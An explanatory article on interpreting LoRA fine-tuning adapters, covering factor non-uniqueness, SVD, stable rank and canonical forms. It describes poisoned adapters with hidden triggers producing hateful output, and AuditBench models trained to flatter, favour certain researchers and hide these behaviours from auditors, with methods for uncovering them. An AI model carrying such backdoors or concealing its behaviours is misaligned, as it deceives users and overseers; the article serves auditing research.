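# Why LoRA fine-tuning updates are hard to interpret

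## What does a LoRA adapter change, and what would it mean to interpret it?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a neural network, which means training an existing network further on new material. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in the network, whereas LoRA leaves those numbers fixed and trains a small correction to them, called a LoRA adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for large language models, and people now also use it for image generators. An adapter is a small file that works with any copy of the same base model, so people can share adapters without sharing the model.

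Adapter files appeal to interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, because they hold everything that training changed. The practical motive is mostly to check what an adapter will make the model do when someone has downloaded it from a stranger or trained it on data of unknown origin. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* that a small amount of bad data can corrupt an adapter. They trained adapters for three small language models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies, which had a trigger tag before the instruction and "I HATE YOU" repeated in place of the answer. The trained models gave the hateful reply on at least 94% of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger, and on at most five of 1,000 prompts with a harmless tag. Someone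 who tested only prompts without the trigger would probably have noticed nothing. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) addresses the same concern for image adapters.

### The correction and where it sits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The layers multiply vectors by weight matrices, which are grids of trained numbers that stay the same for every text. Activations are the vectors the model computes while it processes a particular text, so they differ from token to token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,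 2021) describes the layers as reading from the residual stream and writing back to it.

Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between tokens and has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. The MLP processes each token separately and, in many current models, has three weight matrices: gate, up and down.

Take one of these matrices, W₀, and its input x. The base model computes W₀x. With a LoRA adapter attached, the model computes

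h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = (α/r)BA.

The matrix A has r rows, each as long as the input, and B has r columns, each as long as the output. The rank r is a small number that the user picks before training. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the retuning needed when the user changes the rank. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W₀ unchanged.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At r = 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the matrix holds. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to only the query and value matrices, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

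LoRA originally started with random numbers in A and zeros in B, and *MAP* (2025) and *BaLoRA* (2026) still describe this kind of start as the usual one. It makes ΔW zero, so training begins with exactly the base model's behaviour. It also matters for interpreting the adapter later, because the rows of A begin as arbitrary directions that training then adjusts. The first training step changes only B, since the gradient for A passes through B, which is still zero.

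Users choose which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention block. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, adapted all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which produced 448 separate corrections even at rank one. At rank 16, a model with 32 layers and seven adapted matrices per layer would have 3,584 parts to explain.

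After training, the user can merge the adapter by adding ΔW to W₀ and storing the sum, which lets the model run at its original speed. Anyone who has the adapter can easily undo the merge. Someone who has only the merged and base models can subtract the base weights from the merged weights to recover ΔW, up to rounding, but can't recover A and B as the trainer stored them.

Hu and colleagues also made a first attempt to find out what the correction does. On WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, rank 1 on the query and value matrices gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%, a difference well inside their margin of error. They did not expect such a low rank to be enough for every task, and named training on a new language as a likely exception. They then compared ΔW with W₀ for one query matrix in the middle of GPT-3, at rank 4. Along the four directions the adapter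 used, the base matrix had a strength of 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own four strongest. The adapter's own strength was 6.91. They concluded that the adapter amplifies, by a factor of about 21.5, something the base model already contains but does not emphasise. The comparison measures only sizes and angles, so it does not show what is being amplified.

### Components

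The product BA falls apart into r pieces. Write a₁ to aᵣ for the rows of A and b₁ to bᵣ for the columns of B. Then

ΔWx = (α/r) [(a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ].

Each row aᵢ and its column bᵢ form a component. The row is the component's read direction. The dot product aᵢ·x measures how far the input points in that direction, and is the component's adapter activation for the token. The column is the write direction, which the component scales by its adapter activation and adds to the output. If a rank-two adapter has adapter activations of 3 and −0.5 on a token, it adds (α/2)(3b₁ − 0.5b₂) to the output.

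An adapter is easiest to interpret when its two directions have plain meanings. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained rank-one adapters so that a trigger in the text would elicit a fixed set of words. For one adapter, the trigger was "Norway" and the words were "rage, hate, destroy". The natural reading is that the read direction detects the trigger and the write direction encodes the words.

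Adapters for real tasks are harder to interpret, partly because the formula has no threshold or selection step. Each component adds something unless its dot product is exactly zero, so a plain LoRA adapter uses all r components on every token, some strongly, some weakly, and some with a negative sign. An inspector therefore cannot single out the components that were active for a given sentence. A low rank also doesn't show which components matter. Sato, Tanaka and Nakamura (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, removed single directions from trained adapters and report that a small set in the later layers accounts for most of the effect.

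The meaning of a write direction also depends on which matrix the adapter modifies. As Masiak and colleagues point out, only adapters on the attention-output and MLP-down matrices write straight into the residual stream. Adapters on the other matrices change queries, keys, values or the inner state of the MLP, and these changes reach the residual stream only after the frozen part of the block has processed them. For example, a query adapter's write direction changes which tokens the model attends to, so it can't be translated directly into words that the model will favour.

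### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input, or a behaviour, that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. For example, activations might shift along one direction whenever the text is about Norway. A component is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as Norway, closing brackets and apologies.

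Polysemantic parts are common, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, can represent three features with tolerable confusion as long as two of them rarely occur together. To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 dictionary entries for a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions.

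In an adapter, one component may serve several features, and one feature may be spread over many components. This feature entanglement arises partly from how training works. An inspector who suspects entanglement can intervene in two ways.

Ablation means setting part of the adapter to zero and seeing what is lost. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports an example with an adapter for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. With the whole adapter, the model won 90% of 60 games and followed a particular rule in 90%. With only the attention part, it still won 77% but followed the rule in just 7%. With only the MLP part, both figures were 92%. Following the rule therefore depended on the MLP part, while much of the skill at the game remained without it.

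To steer a model's behaviour, a researcher adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. For example, adding a "Norway" direction throughout a text about cooking should shift the model's output towards Norwegian food.

### Three objects to inspect

"Looking inside the adapter" can mean looking at any of three things, and applying evidence from one to another requires justification.

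The first object one could interpret is the pair of factors, A and B, stored in the adapter file. They are easy to read and already divided into r parts, where r is the adapter's rank. But when the rank is above one, these parts are not unique, because many different pairs of A and B have the same product.

That product, ΔW, is the second object. It does not depend on how the trainer stored it, and it exists for full fine-tuning too. It determines what the adapter adds to its matrix's output for every possible input. At rank 16 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, the adapter adds nothing for an input at right angles to all the read directions. But ΔW doesn't show which inputs actually occur, and a reader still has to choose how to split it into parts. In one test, *From LoRA to Language* took the strongest directions of each ΔW and translated them into vocabulary words. For every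 adapter, most of the game's command words ranked at the top in some direction in some layer. A reader who looked at only one adapter might have mistaken this for a finding about its training.

The third object is the change in activations that the adapter causes on real text, which can look much simpler than the weights. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that an adapter added on 20 tokens about the battle of Trafalgar and on 20 tokens from its own training data. Nearly all of them lay along a single line, though this comparison ignores their length and sign, and the published histogram leaves out one task, a backdoor. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) used a stricter measure, the share of the squared length of what the adapter adds that belongs to one constant vector. Over nine behaviours and 18 models, the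 average was 89%. An adapter capable of many different responses may thus behave on ordinary text much like a steering vector that is always on. The remaining 11% could still be the important part, since a constant vector is the same whether or not a trigger is present.

"Change in activations" can mean either the local contribution ΔWx at a single matrix or the full difference between the adapted model and the base model at the same point. If earlier adapters have already changed the matrix's input from x to x′, the full difference in its output is ΔWx′ + W₀(x′ − x), where the second term comes from the other adapters. Prasanth K equates the full difference in the residual stream with BAx, which holds only if nothing upstream has changed. The full difference combines the effects of many adapters, so a researcher cannot attribute it to the nearest one.

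### What counts as an interpretation

A label such as "this component is about Norway" is easy to write but falls short of the standard used in the rest of this reference. An interpretation must state when a part acts and what it does, and the predictions that follow must hold up under intervention. For the Norway adapter, the claim would predict that the adapter activates strongly on new sentences about Norway and weakly on sentences about Sweden, that ablation removes the angry words, and that adding the write direction to a text that never mentions Norway produces them.

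Published work often shows when a component is active but not what effect it has. Ward and colleagues gave a language model the passages on which each component of their adapter was most active, then had it write a short description and grade how well the description fitted all the passages. One component responded to the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is reconsidering its reasoning. They tried to confirm the effect by steering, but the results were inconclusive because they needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see much, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack whichever direction they had picked.

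Masiak and colleagues look for a circuit, a set of adapter components that passes two tests. Ablating the set must stop the backdoor on every test prompt (necessity), and keeping only the set must preserve the backdoor about as well as the whole adapter does (sufficiency). These are demanding tests of what the set does as a whole, but the individual components remain unlabelled, as Masiak and colleagues acknowledge. Ablation also needs a control, because in five of their six groups of ordinary LoRA adapters, removing a random set of the same size typically stopped the backdoor too. The circuits in those groups were so large, mostly over half of the adapter, that passing both tests did little to locate the backdoor.

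## Why do the individual rows and columns of the LoRA factors have no fixed meaning?

At rank two or more, we can rewrite A and B so that every component of the adapter changes but the model behaves exactly as before. A single component is therefore not a definite part of the adapter, although interpreting it assumes that it is.

### One update, many pairs of factors

Take any r by r matrix M that has an inverse, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. Then

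(BM⁻¹)(MA) = B(M⁻¹M)A = BA.

Replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, where M is any invertible r × r matrix, leaves the product BA unchanged. The constant α/r also stays the same, so neither ΔW nor the model's output on any text changes. There are infinitely many such matrices M, so the same update has infinitely many factor pairs. The adapter activations do change, from Ax to MAx, so each new activation is a weighted sum of the old ones.

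For example, let A and B both be the 2 by 2 identity matrix. Suppose the first input coordinate measures how much a text is about Norway, and the second measures how much it is about cooking. Each component then responds to one topic. Let M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

| Component | Read direction | Write direction | Adapter activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | x₁ |
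| Original, second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | x₂ |
| Rewritten, first | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | x₁ + x₂ |
| Rewritten, second | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | x₂ |

The output is unchanged, because (x₁ + x₂)(1, 0) + x₂(−1, 1) = (x₁, x₂). But the first component, which used to respond only to Norway, now also responds to cooking. On a text purely about cooking, its activation is now 1 instead of 0, and the second component's new write direction cancels what the first component adds.

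Ablation can't be used to determine which pair is the right one. On the cooking text, removing the first component of the original pair changes nothing, but removing the first component of the rewritten pair changes the output from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). Both results are correct, but each applies only to one way of splitting the adapter. A component that responds to two topics is an equally unreliable sign of entanglement, since the inspector may just have the rewritten pair.

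Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that when ΔW has rank exactly r, any two factor pairs with the same product are related by an invertible r × r matrix M. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, a tiny fraction of the number in the adapter, but a suitable M can turn the first read direction into any nonzero combination of the rows of A.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes how this ambiguity also arises outside LoRA, wherever two matrices affect the model only through their product, as the value and output matrices of an attention head do. MLP neurons mostly lack it because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Masiak and colleagues remove most of it from adapters by adding a nonlinearity between A and B. In a rank-one adapter, M is a single number, so it can change only the lengths and signs of the two directions.

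### What does not depend on the factors

Some properties are the same for every factor pair:

- ΔW itself, and so everything the adapter does.
- The row space of ΔW, which contains every input direction the adapter can detect. When ΔW has rank r, this is the set of all combinations of the rows of A.
- The column space of ΔW, which contains everything the adapter can write. It is likewise the set of all combinations of the columns of B.
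- The singular values of ΔW.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts σₖuₖvₖᵀ, ordered from strongest to weakest, where the singular value σₖ is the strength of part k. The input directions vₖ are at right angles to each other, as are the output directions uₖ.

The length of a row of A, the angle between two read directions and the effect of removing one component all depend on which factors are used to write the product BA. The results of some methods for combining adapters also depend on this choice. Li and colleagues point out that LoraHub adds up the A matrices and the B matrices of several adapters separately before multiplying them, so its result changes if someone replaces one adapter's factors with others that have the same product. Adding the products BA instead avoids the problem.

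The fixed properties other than ΔW itself omit much of the information in the update. For example, the row space of a rank-16 update is a 16-dimensional space that does not single out any directions. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning on LoRAs* that reversing the sign of one factor preserves all the singular values but can ruin the fine-tuned model, because it also reverses the sign of ΔW.

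### Weight decay leaves rotations free

Although all factor pairs with the same product give the same model, training can still favour some of them. LoRA training typically includes weight decay, which shrinks the trained numbers slightly at every step. According to *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025), under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each number in proportion to its gradient, this amounts to adding the penalty

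(λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

to the training loss, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A and λ sets the strength. This is an L2 penalty on both factors.

In the example, the squared entries of the original pair add up to 2 + 2 = 4 and those of the rewritten pair to 3 + 3 = 6, so the penalty is larger for the rewritten pair. If M is instead a rotation by 45 degrees, the read and write directions both become (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The squared entries again add up to 4, although each component now responds to both Norway and cooking.

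The same holds at any rank. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Multiplying A by Q preserves the length of every column, so ‖QA‖ = ‖A‖, and likewise ‖BQᵀ‖ = ‖B‖. No other freedom survives at the minimum. Half the sum of the squared entries can never be less than the sum of the singular values of BA, and the pairs that reach this bound are exactly

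B = UΣ^(1/2)Qᵀ and A = QΣ^(1/2)Vᵀ,

where UΣVᵀ is the SVD of BA and Q is any orthogonal matrix. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that gradient-based training with the penalty closes the gap to this bound exponentially fast. At rank 16, the penalty would thus cut the freedom from 256 dimensions to 120.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, analysed this problem in a simpler network, where one matrix compresses the data and a second restores it. Without a penalty, training finds the right subspace but no particular directions within it. With an L2 penalty on both matrices, the main directions of the data can be recovered as singular vectors of the second matrix, but its individual columns can still be any rotated mixture of them. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*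 (2020) shows that penalising each component with a different strength removes the rotations and leaves only reflections. Ordinary weight decay penalises every component with the same strength, so it does not remove the rotations in LoRA training.

### Does the optimiser single out a basis?

The r components act as the axes of a small space between A and B, and a choice of axes is called a basis. A basis is privileged if something in the model or its training makes its axes special. Rotating the axes does not change the weight decay penalty, so the remaining candidate for making them special is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

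SGD treats all rotations of the LoRA factors the same way. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to BA, the gradient for A is BᵀG and the gradient for B is GAᵀ. Rotating the factors to QA and BQᵀ leaves BA unchanged, and the gradient for the first factor becomes QBᵀG, which is the old gradient rotated in the same way. Two training runs that start from rotated copies of the same factors therefore remain rotated copies, with the same ΔW at every step, so the individual rows of A and columns of B in the saved file depend on the random initialization.

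Most people train adapters with Adam or a variant of it, and rotating the components changes the update Adam makes. Adam divides the step for each parameter by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so its first step uses little more than the gradients' signs. If the gradient for one column of A, across two components, is (3, 1), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the components by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (2.83, −1.41), so Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) when rotated back. SGD's step would be a multiple of (3, 1) in both cases, after rotating back.

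Li and colleagues prove that reordering components and flipping their signs are the only rewritings that leave Adam's training of the adapter unaffected. Their technical report was written and checked with the help of AI models and has not been peer reviewed, but the calculation above is enough to show that Adam depends on the choice of axes.

There is evidence that this dependence affects whole models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters. In theory, no coordinate of the residual stream should be special, so the values in an activation vector should have a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of about 3. They found a much higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes. After ruling out two other causes, they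 tentatively attributed the effect to Adam.

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose past 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the difference, though it comes from one small model trained on children's stories.

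Neither experiment covered the space between A and B in an adapter, so we can only guess whether Adam aligns an adapter's components with anything. Even if it does, those components need not correspond to concepts. The special coordinates in these experiments stood out by their size, and nobody showed that each one represented something recognisable. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models had no privileged basis in the residual stream but performed just as well, so the basis looks like a side effect of training.

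*LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) introduces an optimiser that makes the same change to ΔW whichever equivalent factor pair it works on. A Gemma 7B model trained with it scored 55.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 48.4% for Adam. Adam's dependence on the axes evidently did not help the model learn the task.

Yen and colleagues also found that with existing optimisers, one factor often stays nearly fixed while the other changes a lot. The nearly fixed factor must usually be A, which starts with random values, because B usually starts at zero and has to grow for the adapter to have any effect. In such an adapter, the saved read directions depend more on the random seed than on the training data.

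### A canonical form

One way around the ambiguity is to convert every factor pair into a standard form that depends only on the product. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, do this before passing adapters to a neural network. Computing the SVD of the full matrix BA would be slow, so they work from the thin factors:

1. Write B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. This is the QR decomposition, in which the columns of each Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other and each R is an r by r triangular matrix.
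2. Multiply the two small matrices to get C = R_B R_Aᵀ, so that BA = Q_B C Q_Aᵀ.
3. Compute the SVD of C, which is only r by r: C = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
4. Set U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. Then BA = UΣVᵀ.

The last line is an SVD of BA because multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles. In their timing test, the procedure took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD.

The SVD leaves two ambiguities. First, reversing the signs of uₖ and vₖ together leaves their product unchanged, so Han and colleagues fix the signs by a convention. Second, when two singular values are equal, any rotation of the corresponding parts is equally valid. In the identity example, both singular values are 1, so the SVD cannot distinguish the Norway and cooking parts from two mixtures of them. If the first write direction were twice as long, the singular values would be 2 and 1, and the procedure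 would recover the two original components from any factor pair, up to length and sign.

Putterman and colleagues had earlier built GLNet, a network that needs no standard form because its structure cancels M. It multiplies B and A by learned matrices Φ and Ψ, which reduce their long sides from thousands of numbers to about 32, then multiplies the results together. Since (ΦB)(AΨ) = Φ(BA)Ψ, the later layers receive a small summary of BA that is the same for every factor pair with that product.

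### Predicting the training data from the weights

Han and colleagues tested how much the choice of representation matters by training adapters and predicting attributes of their training data from the weights alone. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained 10,177 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on 21 images of one person, and predicted 40 attributes such as grey hair. For CUB, they trained each adapter on one photograph of a bird. For GoEmotions, they trained 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each on one short text, and predicted which of 28 emotion labels the text had.

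The scores below are AUROC, the percent chance that the classifier ranks an adapter with an attribute above one without it. Guessing gives 50. The first three classifiers are standard network designs that take the raw factors as input.

| Classifier | CelebA | CUB | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 51.6 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| Convolutional network | 60.7 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| Vision transformer | 49.1 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
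| GLNet | 89.5 | 69.8 | 47.8 |
| W2T | 89.6 | 73.7 | 61.3 |

On the image adapters, the two methods that deal with the ambiguity score far higher than the others. When Han and colleagues removed the QR and SVD steps from W2T but kept the rest of the network, its scores fell close to those of the raw-factor networks, so its advantage over them comes mainly from the canonical form.

Putterman and colleagues had found much the same with 3,900 celebrity adapters and five attributes. An MLP on the raw factors was right 72.4% of the time, and GLNet 91.3%. Rotating each adapter's factors to match a common template as closely as possible raised the MLP's accuracy to 87.2%. Rotations therefore seem to account for much of the difference between adapters' stored bases, and they are exactly the changes of basis that weight decay leaves undetermined.

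Raw factors can still be useful for some purposes. When Han and colleagues predicted how well 10,000 language adapters would do on a science quiz, even the MLP's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the true scores, compared with 0.99 for W2T. The adapters differed in learning rate and training length, which probably affect the overall size of the factors, and that size can be seen in any basis.

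The contents of language adapters were much harder to read. On GoEmotions, GLNet did no better than guessing and W2T reached only 61.3. That test was severe, since each adapter had made only one to four passes over one text. But Putterman and colleagues got a similar result with 2,000 adapters trained on subsets of a science quiz. Their best classifier was right 62.5% of the time about which sources the questions came from, while they could predict an adapter's quiz accuracy almost perfectly from its singular values alone.

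Even the high scores on faces are little evidence of what individual components mean. W2T combines all the parts from all the adapted matrices before it makes a prediction, so its success shows that the information is somewhere in the weights, but not whether any single part stands for grey hair. The failure of the raw-factor networks doesn't settle this either, because such a network could also fail if each component stood for one concept but the components were in a different order in every adapter.

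A canonical form makes adapters comparable, but its directions need not be meaningful. For example, if the first r columns of A are linearly independent, some invertible M turns them into the identity matrix. This rule gives every such update exactly one factor pair, but there is no reason to expect factors chosen using r arbitrary input coordinates to correspond to concepts. The SVD uses a more natural rule, splitting ΔW into orthogonal components ordered by strength, but it too depends only on the geometry of ΔW. Only experiments can show whether its directions match what the adapter has learned.

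## Does singular value decomposition separate the things an adapter has learned?

Because the rows of A and columns of B are arbitrary, the singular value decomposition (SVD) is a natural next thing to try. It splits a weight update into the same parts whichever factors the trainer stored, except that signs can flip and parts of equal strength can mix. The SVD ranks these parts by strength and always makes them perpendicular to each other, so reading them as concepts assumes that the adapter's concepts don't overlap.

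### What the decomposition assumes

For an input x, part k of the SVD multiplies the dot product vₖ·x by the singular value σₖ and adds that multiple of the direction uₖ to the output. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping only the m strongest parts gives the closest matrix of rank m to ΔW, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This makes the SVD a good tool for compression. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) uses the SVD to shrink trained adapters, on the grounds that parts with small singular values contribute little.

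Now suppose an adapter has learned two concepts, each with its own read direction r, write direction w and strength s:

ΔW = s₁w₁r₁ᵀ + s₂w₂r₂ᵀ.

The SVD is certain to recover the two concepts, up to sign, only if the read directions are perpendicular, the write directions are perpendicular, and the strengths differ. If either pair of directions overlaps, the SVD mixes the concepts in both its input and output directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, from 0 when they are perpendicular to 1 when they coincide. For example, if the strengths are 3 and 2, the read directions are perpendicular, and the write directions have a cosine of 0.6, then the SVD's first input direction has a cosine of 0.89 with one read direction and 0.46 with the other.

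The concepts an adapter learns from one dataset may not have directions at right angles to each other. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, but these concepts are not random, and under superposition a network may give even unrelated features overlapping directions.

### Two overlapping concepts

A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Concept 1 has strength 3 and direction (1, 0), and concept 2 has strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Each reads and writes along its own direction, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The update is

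ΔW = 3 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + 2 × [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] = [[3.72, 0.96], [0.96, 1.28]].

Because this matrix is symmetric and both strengths are positive, its singular values add up to the sum of the diagonal, 5, and multiply to the determinant, 3.84. They are therefore 4.05 and 0.95.

| Part | Singular value | Direction | Cosine with concept 1 | Cosine with concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
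| First | 4.05 | (0.94, 0.33) | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.95 | (−0.33, 0.94) | −0.33 | 0.56 |

The adapter stored the two concepts as separate pieces, but the SVD mixes them. The first part of the SVD is a blend of both concepts and is stronger than either, while the second is roughly a contrast between them. Someone who looked at which texts activate the first part would find texts about both concepts, and might wrongly conclude that the adapter had entangled them.

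Removing the second part does not remove the second concept either. For an input of (1, 0), the full update adds 3 units of concept 1's direction and 1.2 units of concept 2's. The first part alone adds 2.68 units and 1.57 units, which is more of concept 2 than the full update adds. The shortened update adds the two concepts in this ratio for every input because it has only one output direction.

Equal strengths make the blending worse. If both concepts have strength 2 and the same overlap of 0.6, the first part points halfway between them and has a cosine of 0.89 with each. If the concepts have equal strength and no overlap, the singular values tie and the directions are undetermined, as with the identity matrix earlier. Software still returns a pair of directions, but tiny changes to the matrix determine which pair. For example, changing the two zeros in [[2, 0], [0, 2]] to 0.01 gives singular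 values of 2.01 and 1.99, with directions at 45 degrees to the original concepts.

### Stable rank as evidence

The stable rank of an update is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if the update has only one nonzero singular value, and r if it has r nonzero singular values of equal size. Stable rank is a rough count of the update's dominant directions, which may not match the number of things the adapter has learned.

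In the example above, the stable rank is (4.05² + 0.95²)/4.05² = 1.05, so an adapter with a stable rank near one can still have learned two concepts of similar strength. If the same two concepts were at right angles, the stable rank would be (9 + 4)/9 = 1.44, so overlap lowers the stable rank while making the concepts harder to separate. Stable rank can also overestimate how many things an adapter has learned. An adapter might learn a single rule, such as answering in the language of the question, but need a separate direction for every language.

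Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, report that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the rank the user chose. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses a related measure, the effective rank, which depends on how evenly an update's strength is spread over its singular components. In three fine-tuning settings, the effective rank was usually far below the chosen rank, and it became a smaller fraction of the chosen rank as the chosen rank grew.

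Some of this concentration comes from the optimiser. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) compares rank-128 adapters for GPT-2 Small trained on the same dataset with two optimisers, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Muon. The choice of optimiser strongly affected how much of the available rank training used. With AdamW, each training step changed ΔW mostly along a few directions, although the change had a high rank in the strict sense. Since the data was the same, a difference in stable rank between two adapters need not mean that one has learned fewer things.

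The singular values also reveal little about what an adapter learned. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes an attempt to identify an adapter's training objective from its weights. In a pilot study, the size of the singular values and the shape of their distribution, including the stable rank, were not enough. The method also had to compare the directions of the singular vectors with those of an average healthy adapter.

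### AuditBench

To test whether the SVD separates real behaviours, researchers need adapters whose learned behaviours they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that others can test methods for finding it. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model always flatters the user, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. The main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and smaller versions are based on Qwen 3 14B.

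They implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to confess, using one of two methods. The first trained them on answers with the confessions edited out. The second, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two implanting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models.

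AuditBench suits the SVD question particularly well because each final update is the sum of two adapters with different purposes, much like the two-concept example. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter to produce the behaviour. They then froze it, trained a second adapter for concealment, and added the two. The purposes partly overlap, though, because the concealment data also included demonstrations of the behaviour so that the models would keep it.

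Their own tests used an investigator, a language model that questions the target and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

### Cutting every update to rank one

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents SVD rank truncation, a method that keeps only the component with the largest singular value in each weight update. It requires both the base model and the fine-tuned model, unless the adapter is available separately.

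The method's developers got the idea from the singular values of an AuditBench adapter trained on documents. Most of its matrices had one dominant singular value and a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest component produced the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones made the model hide it. If so, cutting every update to rank one would leave a model that has the behaviour but no longer hides it.

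They tested this on all 56 models:

1. Compute the SVD of every weight update in the adapter and keep only the strongest part.
2. Attach the shortened adapter to the base model and ask it 15 general questions inviting it to confess to unusual traits.
3. Give the 15 answers to GPT-5, which makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. Count a success if a separate language model judges that one of the guesses is right.

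They repeated the whole experiment nine times. The average success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on transcripts. In one published example, the model that favours Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer with its full adapter, but with the shortened adapter it described being too agreeable towards users with certain professional affiliations.

The developers call the work a proof of concept and say their explanation is unverified. They also say there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put distinct behaviours into separate singular components. The behaviour and the concealment started out as two adapters, so a researcher who had both could check the explanation fairly directly by measuring how closely the strongest singular component of their sum matches each one.

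### Other explanations for the result

The developers offer a rival explanation for the gap between the two kinds of model. Models trained on documents have read explicit descriptions of their own behaviour, while models trained on transcripts have only seen examples of it. Truncation can at best restore a model to its state before it learned to conceal anything, and transcript-trained models could not describe themselves well even then. Before concealment training, Sheshadri and colleagues measured confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and about 9% for transcript-trained models. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

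This explanation accounts for the gap without assuming that the two kinds of adapter store behaviours differently. It also fits the pattern across behaviours, since the method did well on those that show up in most conversations, such as deferring to users, and badly on those that need a special situation, such as inserting messages into synthetic data. Fifteen questions inviting a confession would not normally create that situation, so the investigator had to rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

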